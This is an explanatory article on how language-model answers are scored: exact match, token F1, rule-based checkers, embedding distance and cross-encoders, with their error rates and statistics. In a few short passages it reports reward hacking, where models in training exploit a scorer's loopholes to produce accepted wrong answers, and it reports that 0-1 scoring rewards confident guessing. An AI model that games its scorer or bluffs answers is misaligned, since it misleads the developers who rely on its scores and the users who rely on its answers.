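# Scoring language-model answers by exact match or by embedding distance

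## What it means to score an answer

People who test or train language models need to turn the models' answers into numbers. The usual way is to compare each answer with a reference answer, written or chosen beforehand. A reference answer that the tester takes to be correct is called a gold answer. The simplest comparison gives 1 if the two texts are the same and 0 if they differ. Another turns both texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, so a paraphrase can get a high score. A third uses a second language model, the grader, to decide whether the two texts give the same answer. Each method has its own kind of error, which affects published test results and the models that developers train on the scores.

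### The set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines correctness using sets. Each question Q has a set of correct answers, A_Q, which is a subset of all the finite texts a model could produce. A response R is right if it belongs to A_Q and wrong otherwise. This definition assumes that every response is either right or wrong, which is easy to accept when the question asks for the date of a treaty and much harder when it asks for a poem.

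In practice, the tester has only one of the acceptable answers, or perhaps three or four, and has to guess from a response's resemblance to those whether it belongs in the full set. Each scoring method approximates this membership test using a different kind of resemblance. Exact match requires the response to be identical to a known answer, embedding distance measures how close the two are, and a grader looks for equivalence in the context of the question.

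How well a scoring method works depends a good deal on A_Q, the set of correct answers to the question Q. If A_Q has a single member, comparing strings is enough. A correct answer in mathematics may have infinitely many equivalent forms, but a program that applies the rules of algebra can often recognise them all. Prose has no such rules for deciding whether two answers are equivalent, and a prose answer has too many paraphrases to list.

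For some questions, a tester can check whether an answer is correct without a reference answer. Suppose the task is to produce a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop. There are infinitely many correct answers, and they need not resemble one another, but a short program can check for a loop. Chandak and colleagues use this case to show that matching a response to a reference is sometimes harder than checking the response itself. A tester can also check a computer program directly, by running it against a set of tests. Most questions in ordinary language can't be checked this way, so the tester compares the response with a reference answer.

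### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure can check whether an answer is right or wrong, and open-ended if it has too many acceptable answers to list. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using mathematics and code as examples of verifiable tasks and open-ended chat as an example of the other kind. It also divides verifiable problems into easy ones, which simple rules can grade, and hard ones, where recognizing that two answers are equivalent takes some reasoning.

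A task's subject is a poor guide to how its answers should be scored. In finance, a small program can check the answer to a question about a bond's yield, but not the answer to whether a company should refinance its debt. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, trained a classifier that reads only a finance question and predicts whether a compact rule could check an answer reliably. On validation questions, 98% of those it marked as checkable were checkable, and it found 92% of the checkable ones. Evidently, the question alone is usually enough to tell whether a rule can check the answer.

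Rewriting a question can also change whether a rule can check the answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) takes tasks with no single right response, shows the model two candidate responses, and asks which is better. The model replies A or B, which a rule can check. *FEVO* (2025) does the reverse, turning multiple-choice finance questions into free-response ones and keeping only those with a reference answer that is easy to compare. It calls these questions "open-ended" in a looser sense, since they no longer list options but can still be verified.

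Multiple choice shrinks A_Q to one option, which makes scoring trivial, but the model now has to recognise a correct answer instead of producing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It still picked the right option 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) about common misconceptions. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro it reached 41%, where guessing would give 10%. Part of a multiple-choice score may therefore have little to do with answering the question.

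### Exact match and token F1

The 0-1 loss is a penalty of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any other. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, write it as a comparison between two labels, after a function has mapped each text to the label it expresses:

loss(a, b) = 0 if a = b, and 1 if a ≠ b

The comparison is trivial, so all the difficulty is in the mapping. Exact match uses about the simplest mapping possible. It lightly normalizes both strings, then checks whether they are identical. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response and applies string, numeric or symbolic rules, so it can accept "0.5" for "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives this pair as an example where a string comparison may fail.

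The best-known clean-up steps come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The official scoring script (Hugging Face hosts a copy) puts the response and the gold answers in lower case, deletes punctuation, drops "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. It then compares the response with each gold answer for that question and keeps the best result.

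These steps are harmless for most short phrases, but they can change the value of a number. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5 million" into "15 million", so the script would accept either answer when the other is correct. VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, keeps the decimal point and also converts number words to digits, according to its *Results Format Overview*. Two testers who both report "exact match" can therefore be using different tests.

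SQuAD's second measure, token F1, gives partial credit. It treats both texts as bags of words and computes precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the gold answer, and recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues also scored people this way. They took one crowdworker's answer to each test question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as gold. Humans reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from optional words. For example, one person chose "monsoon trough" and another chose "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is gold, the shorter one gets 0 on exact match and about 0.67 on F1 (precision 1, recall one half). The human score of 77.0% is therefore partly a result of how exact match treats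 optional words.

Token F1 gives partial credit to a correct answer with extra words, which exact match would reject, but like exact match it gives no credit for synonyms. It also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" gets full marks when the reference answer is "man bites dog".

### Embeddings and cosine distance

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts lie close together. The lists are long: Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings* gives 3,072 numbers per text for its gemini-embedding-001 model. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

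cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity. To mark answers right or wrong, the tester picks a threshold and counts every answer with a similarity above it as correct.

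*PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for sending easy questions to a cheaper model. It uses a 0-1 loss for verifiable tasks and a cosine distance for generated text, although its experiments also apply the cosine distance to competition mathematics, where answers can be checked. The cosine distance is measured from the output of a stronger model, not from the gold answer. The stronger model may be wrong, so a low distance shows agreement with that model but not necessarily correctness.

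### One question, four responses

This example scores four responses to the question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?", whose gold answer is "1989". The embedding vectors below are invented and have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short. The gold answer's vector is (1, 0).

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Invented vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
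| 1989 | yes | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | yes | 0 | 0.33 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| nineteen eighty-nine | yes | 0 | 0 | (12, 5) | 0.92 |
| 1988 | no | 0 | 0 | (24, 7) | 0.96 |

After SQuAD's clean-up, the full sentence still has five words, "berlin wall fell in 1989", so it isn't an exact match for "1989". One of the five words matches, which gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. The spelled-out year shares no word with the gold answer, but it would match under a rule like VQA's, which converts number words to digits, if that rule covered years. The dot product of the full sentence's vector with (1, 0) is 4, and the vectors' lengths are 5 and 1, so their cosine similarity is 4/5.

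The wrong year is closer to the gold answer than two of the correct responses are. The vectors are invented, and others could have given a different order, but this order is plausible. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally captured numerical detail poorly, such as the difference between growth of 2% and growth of 20%.

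No threshold works with these vectors. A threshold of 0.75 accepts all four responses. A threshold of 0.90 accepts the wrong year and rejects the full sentence. Any threshold above 0.96 accepts only the identical string, which gives the same result as exact match but takes more computation.

### Error rates and measured accuracy

A false positive is a wrong answer scored as correct, and a false negative is a correct answer scored as wrong. The false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers that are false positives, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of correct answers that are false negatives. Both rates depend on what the tester means by correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if sound reasoning is part of the aim, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

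Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect score has J = 1. At J = 0 the score is useless because it accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, and below 0 it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. In the Berlin Wall example, exact match accepts one of the three correct answers and rejects the only wrong one, so J is 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. The cosine score at a threshold of 0.90 accepts two of the three correct answers but also the wrong one, so J is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3.

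The accuracy that a tester measures is the share of responses the score accepts. Those are the correct responses it did not reject plus the wrong ones it let through, and rearranging that sum gives one line:

measured accuracy = false-positive rate + J × true accuracy

True accuracy in the example is 75%. Exact match gives 0 + 1/3 × 75%, or 25%. The cosine score at 0.90 gives 100% − 1/3 × 75%, or 75%. This matches the true accuracy, even though the score is worse than useless, because the wrongly accepted answers and the wrongly rejected ones cancel out. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

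Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a more ordinary case, in which a judge model has a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, so J is 0.6. Measured accuracy is then too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any model above it. A model that is right half the time scores 60% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

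A tester who knows the two rates can estimate the true accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured accuracy and dividing by J to correct for the scorer's errors. Lee and colleagues credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is fragile when J is small. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the measurement, so at J = 0.1 an error of one percentage point becomes ten.

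Reusing the same rates for several models also assumes that the rates don't vary from model to model. Exact match may violate this assumption. If two models are right equally often, but one replies "1989" and the other replies in full sentences, exact match will score the first far higher.

### Three uses of a score

Testers use scores to report average performance, and a correction like the one above can help with that. Systems also use scores to choose which of many sampled responses to a question to return, usually without a gold answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes two common methods. Self-consistency groups the samples by final answer and returns the most frequent answer, so it needs a test of whether two samples agree. Best-of-N has a trained model rate each sample and returns the one with the highest rating. Correcting an average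 doesn't help with either method, because both depend on the order of the candidates within a single question.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model generate responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The same scorer can be used for training and testing, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a model built for both. Gupta and Joshi show that when training compares each response with others to the same question, the false-positive rate cancels out and J scales the remaining signal. This result holds only if the scorer's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. That condition can fail because a model in training can learn to produce whatever wrong answers its scorer accepts.

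## The case for exact match

The main defenders of exact match are benchmark designers and developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers. They defend the use of a fixed program that always scores a given answer the same way. String comparison is the simplest such program, but they seldom rely on it alone.

### Cost, repeatability and inspection

Such programs cost very little to run. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from four mathematics checkers using five ordinary CPU nodes and no language model. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing these checkers, describes them as usually faster, cheaper and more reproducible than a language-model judge.

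Exact-match scores are also easy to audit, as Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out. Anyone who doubts a score can read the rule behind it, correct the rule and run the program again. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted to its public leaderboard, using a new open checker called Math-Verify, because the mathematics scoring was faulty.

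An exact-match checker's verdicts are repeatable only if its settings stay the same. Xin found that two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs in the audit, and recommends that testers report the checker's name, version and settings. Scores can also vary because of the model under test. According to *evalci* (2026), when a model samples its answers at random, two runs of it can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

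Rules also suit developers who train on the score, because a rule has no learned part for the model to exploit. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company left out neural reward models (networks trained to rate answers) because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Rules can have loopholes too, but a developer can find them by reading the code.

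### The steps of a rule-based checker

NVIDIA advises starting with the narrowest rule that accepts every valid answer. Many checkers compare plain strings first and run more elaborate tests only if that comparison fails. For example, if the gold answer is 3/4 and a response ends with "The final answer is 0.750," the strings don't match, so the checker runs a further test.

The program first has to find the answer within the response. Developers usually ask the model to put it in a box (a typesetting command) or after a label such as "Answer:". The program uses the last marked answer, since earlier ones may come from abandoned working. The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) also accepts the phrase "the final answer is", so it would extract 0.750 here. It doesn't fall back on the last number in the response, because a number in the working may happen to equal the gold answer, and the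 checker would reward a response that never gave that answer. In multiple-choice tests, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) marks a response wrong if the program can't find a letter. NVIDIA recommends recording such cases separately from mismatches, so that formatting problems aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

**Clean-up.** The program then removes differences that don't matter for the task, such as spaces, currency signs and thousands separators. In the example, it deletes the final full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures Xin counted for Math-Verify's default configuration. Careless parsing can also remove part of an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that one checker lost the exponent when it read a².

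**Aliases.** Many questions have several acceptable short answers, so the program compares the response with a list of them, as SQuAD's script does. The list for the author of *Huckleberry Finn* might contain "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens". NVIDIA advises testers to review such lists and warns against replacing synonyms automatically, because this can make two different answers count as the same without anyone noticing.

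**Numeric tolerance.** If the strings still differ, the program tries to read both as numbers and accepts a small difference. Here both are 0.75, so the response passes. A relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the answer, needs care. One checker in Xin's audit allowed a difference of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up, including 10,001 for 10,000. Accepting an off-by-one answer would be harmless for a measured voltage but wrong for a count of permutations. A tolerance of one part in a million, as in NVIDIA's sample code, has the same problem from 1,000,000 up. NVIDIA therefore tells testers to set the tolerance according to the task's units and expected precision.

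**Symbolic equivalence.** The expressions x(x + 1) and x² + x are different strings with the same value. A symbolic checker subtracts one from the other, simplifies the result and accepts the answer if it gets zero. Some expressions take very long to simplify, so the checker in *Entropy Regularization* stops after five seconds. A timeout or a crash doesn't show whether the answer is right, and Xin counts these cases separately. One checker produced a result for only 87.3% of the equivalent pairs, but it accepted all of those.

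Benchmark designers can also choose questions to suit the checker. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, uses only questions whose answers are numbers or objects that the algebra library SymPy can represent. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) criticizes this restriction for narrowing the range of problems. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on the benchmark's purpose. A narrow test with reliable scoring can still rank models on the skill it covers.

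### Unit tests and proof checkers

A 0-1 loss can use any pass-or-fail test, not just a string comparison. SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, counts a repair as correct if the software then passes a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check particular behaviours. Two repairs with hardly a line in common can both pass. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and it accepts any valid proof, however much it differs from the textbook one. Both tests avoid the main weakness of string comparison, which is its dependence on wording.

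Unit tests try only a limited number of cases, so a faulty program can pass them all. Xin cites a finding by Rajan (2026) that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark, accept patches known to be incorrect. Proof checkers don't have this gap, because a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. However, the statement may be wrong if whoever translated the problem into Lean made a mistake. This is one reason benchmarks built on Lean need auditing. Xin cites an audit of five of them by Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) that produced 4,833 findings.

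### The error bar on a proportion

Exact match scores each answer 0 or 1, so the average score is the proportion of answers accepted. A score of 70% on 500 questions means 350 accepted answers, but a mean cosine similarity of 0.70 does not correspond to a count of accepted answers. A grader's yes-or-no verdicts have the same advantage.

A proportion also has a simple standard error, which measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For accuracy p on n independent questions:

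standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.21 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving its width would take 2,000 questions.

Readers can do this calculation for any published accuracy if they know the number of questions. For a score with partial credit, such as token F1, they need the score on every question. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for proportions on such scores anyway, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

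The same arithmetic shows how large a gap between two models has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If two models score about 70% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, and a gap of less than 5.7 points could easily be chance. If they answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the required gap falls to about 4 points.

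Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. These questions aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, one such test, accounting for the shared passages raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

The error bar also doesn't account for the checker's mistakes. If those mistakes bias the measured accuracy, adding questions only narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

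### Partial progress and sudden jumps

One objection to 0-1 scoring is that it gives no credit for partial success. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, gives the example of a model that solves three parts of a four-part problem and gets the same zero as one that solves none. It instead scores each part 0 or 1 and averages the results, so the first model gets 0.75. ByteDance trained a model to judge the parts, but a rule-based checker could do it where the answers are short. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, take a similar approach to intermediate steps. They first train a search agent with a reward of 1 if the text it retrieves contains an accepted answer, and only then reward the final answer.

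All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens (the units in which a model writes, here single digits) and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. Then:

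exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For a five-digit answer, the two measures behave very differently:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with 3% accuracy has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 20 questions, which would make it appear to lack the ability entirely.

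Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed changing, scores improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy.

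Later research has found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability they gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to improve only after their general prediction error fell below a certain level. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of a model. Copying attention patterns (which control what earlier text the model draws on) from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that something inside the model had changed abruptly.

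Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, explain how a jump can be real but hard to tie to a particular model size. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failed group, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but someone training only one model at each size could see a sudden leap.

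*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. A tester who sees a jump in exact match therefore needs a continuous measure to interpret it. Continuous measures also help with forecasting. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) combined statistics on how well 18 models predicted each token of worked solutions. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' rankings by accuracy on six hard benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for rankings by prediction error on general text. They still aimed to forecast accuracy, which makes sense because a sum with one wrong digit is usually no use to the person who asked for it.

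### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Most 0-1 scores give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing and helps to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Some of the nine use a language model as the grader, so replacing string comparison with a grader doesn't remove the incentive to guess.

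Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

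This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under 0-1 scoring, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the second model's score drops to 28, and with a penalty of 3 points it drops to −44, while the first model's score stays at 60.

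Some exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because models would otherwise have to guess how cautious to be. They accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that scoring answers only as correct, wrong or withheld still ignores the difference between small and serious errors. The average score is also no longer the proportion of correct answers, although a tester can report the share of answers in each category separately.

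The penalty also increases the effect of the checker's mistakes on a model's score. Under ordinary 0-1 scoring, a model loses 1 point when the checker rejects a correct answer. Under the proposed rule, it loses that point and also receives the penalty, for a total loss of 1/(1 − t) points, or 10 at t = 0.9. At that threshold, if the checker rejects more than one correct answer in ten, "I don't know" is the better choice even for a model that is certain and right.

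## The case for embedding distance

Exact match and rule-based checkers work poorly when two correct answers share almost no words. Embedding distance can still compare them because it depends on what a trained model has learned about meaning.

### From text to vector

The model that produces an embedding, called an encoder, splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector. It then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Pooling combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, usually by averaging them entry by entry. The Google model described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) averages the token vectors and then applies another function to get the final embedding.

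Averaging discards information about how the token vectors are spread around their mean, so two different texts could end up with nearly the same embedding. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this loss on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, using an index from 0 (no loss) to 1. The index averaged 0.396 for BERT, a general language model from 2018, but between 0.018 and 0.193 for three encoders built from BERT by contrastive training. But one encoder with a different base model did worse than its base.

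Without further training, a language model's averaged vectors are poor at comparing sentences. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested BERT on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the similarity scores put the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. BERT's correlation averaged 0.55, below the 0.61 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) suggests that because models that generate text are trained to predict the next token, their pooled vectors reflect likely next tokens more than similarity between sentences.

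Contrastive training addresses this problem. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases, or questions with passages that answer them. The encoder embeds a batch of pairs, and each text is compared with its own partner and with the other texts in the batch, which serve as negatives. For a text q with partner k⁺, the usual loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, k)/τ) ]

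Here sim is usually cosine similarity, the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when q is much closer to its partner than to anything else, so reducing it moves partners together and other texts apart. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) adds hard negatives, wrong matches that are hard to distinguish from the right one, and a second term that spreads the embeddings out over the space.

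Suppose a text q has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.7 with a single negative. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the contrastive loss is 0.13. It would also be 0.13 if the similarities were 0.5 and 0.3, because the loss depends only on their difference. Training with this loss therefore moves q closer to the right text than to the wrong one, but doesn't give a similarity of 0.8 a fixed meaning, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

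Reimers and Gurevych used a related method, training BERT on about a million sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This raised the average correlation from 0.55 to 0.75.

### Token matching and cross-encoders

Researchers often group embedding distance with two other methods under the name "semantic similarity".

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced, keeps a vector for every token instead of pooling them. It compares each token in one text with every token in the other and keeps the highest cosine similarity. The average over the reference answer's tokens is the recall, the average over the response's tokens is the precision, and F1 combines them as in token F1. In an invented example, the reference is "imported cars" and the response is "cheap foreign cars". If the similarities are 0.80 for "imported"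 and "foreign", 0.95 for the two uses of "cars" and 0.40 for the best match to "cheap", recall is 0.88, precision is 0.72 and F1 is 0.79. Token F1 would be 0.40, because it gives no credit for "foreign".

BERTScore scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale each one to (score − b)/(1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score over a million randomly paired sentences. This makes the scores easier to read without changing their order.

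A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and outputs a similarity score. It doesn't produce a separate vector for either text, so its score is not an embedding distance. Processing the texts together lets it compare them word by word, which seems to help with unfamiliar material. When Reimers and Gurevych tested models on arguments about a topic absent from the training data, a cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for a model that produced one vector per text.

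Cross-encoders are slow when there are many texts to compare. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took a cross-encoder about 50 million runs, or 65 hours, while embedding all 10,000 took about five seconds. The difference is much smaller when each response has only one reference answer, because a cross-encoder needs only one run per response.

A cross-encoder's score can also change when the two texts are swapped, while cosine similarity stays the same. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, found that one cross-encoder gave a score of 0.09 when "11" came before "eleven" and 0.89 when the order was reversed.

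### Paraphrases, partial credit and cost

The main advantage of embedding distance is that a correct paraphrase can score well even if nobody anticipated it. In an example from Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, the gold answer is "National Football League" and the response is "the NFL". Exact match and token F1 both score the response 0, while a single-vector encoder scores it 0.50. A list of aliases would also fix this case, but someone would have to write one for every question.

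Encoders still have to learn aliases, and names are a common source of errors. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus trained an encoder on about 40,000 pairs of names, including 14,131 in which both names referred to the same person. The correlation between its scores and human labels rose from 0.21 to 0.25 on the hardest answers, which shared no words with the gold answer. The gain is small, but the training is done only once, whereas each question needs its own alias list.

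Embedding distance can also score text that has no standard form. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) compares a model's answers with an expert's on a questionnaire about whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. Each numeric answer scores 1 if it matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. No clean-up rule could reduce the written reasoning that comes with each answer to a standard form, so the study scores it by cosine similarity.

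Embedding distance gives a graded score, so a summary that covers most of the reference answer can score higher than one that covers little of it, where exact match would give both 0. But the score measures resemblance, and a response with one altered fact may still closely resemble the reference. Unrelated texts can also score above zero. In the drug study, pieces of reasoning about unrelated questions had similarities of 0.30 to 0.40, so a score of 0.40 there would be no evidence of partial success.

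Scoring by embedding distance requires one short model call per response. The tester can embed the reference answers once and reuse those embeddings for every model under test.

### Correlation with human ratings

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of these methods on answers to questions. It used 942 pairs of answers from SQuAD, 425 from a German counterpart called GermanQuAD, and 3,658 from NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. People rated each pair on a three-level scale from different to equivalent. Risch and colleagues computed the correlation between each score and these ratings, separately for pairs that shared no words and pairs that shared some.

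| Score | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared | GermanQuAD, none | GermanQuAD, some | NQ-open, none | NQ-open, some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| One vector per answer | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore, trained on similarity ratings | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

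Embedding distance has its clearest advantage over token F1 when two answers share no words, because token F1 is then always 0 and can't separate equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones. When the answers do share words, comparing one embedding vector per answer is barely better than token F1 on two of the three datasets.

The cross-encoder, which Risch and colleagues named Semantic Answer Similarity (SAS), has the highest correlations. It reads both answers together instead of comparing their embeddings, so its success is weak support for embedding distance. Its lead also depends on the type of correlation. The table uses Pearson's, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus cleaned the data and used rank correlations. On pairs with no shared words, SAS then scored 0.36 on SQuAD and 0.20 on NQ-open, slightly below the 0.37 and 0.21 from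 comparing a single vector per answer.

NQ-open is the most relevant test because it compares gold answers with models' answers, whereas the SQuAD and GermanQuAD pairs consist of two human answers to the same question. All the methods did worse on NQ-open. On its pairs with no shared words, the single-vector method scored 0.23, close to the 0.21 for METEOR, an older score that matches words and their synonyms.

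Embedding models have improved since 2021, and Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) argue in *CheckEmbed* that one vector can now represent a whole long answer. Earlier methods had to compare long answers token by token or sentence by sentence. Their system samples several answers to a question, embeds each one whole, and compares the vectors with one another and with that of a reference answer, if there is one. They tested it on 238 machine-written biographical passages in which people had marked every sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. With six embedding models, the rank correlation between the system's score and the passages' accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.68 for BERTScore and 0.39 for GPT-4o acting as a judge.

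These results concern agreement among samples, which isn't the same as closeness to a gold answer. Besta and colleagues also tested closeness to a reference, comparing definitions extracted from legal documents with an expert's versions. When the sampled answers closely agreed, they were also close to the expert's version. The paper supports this with example documents but gives no error rate. The system took between a thirtieth and a three-hundredth of the time that methods based on tokens or sentences needed.

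### Correlation and error rates

A score can correlate well with human ratings and still make many mistakes when a tester uses it to mark answers right or wrong. Correlation describes how two sets of numbers rise together over their whole range, while a right-or-wrong verdict depends on which answers fall above a threshold. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, shows how far the two can diverge. He ran six popular encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. Four of the encoders gave these results:

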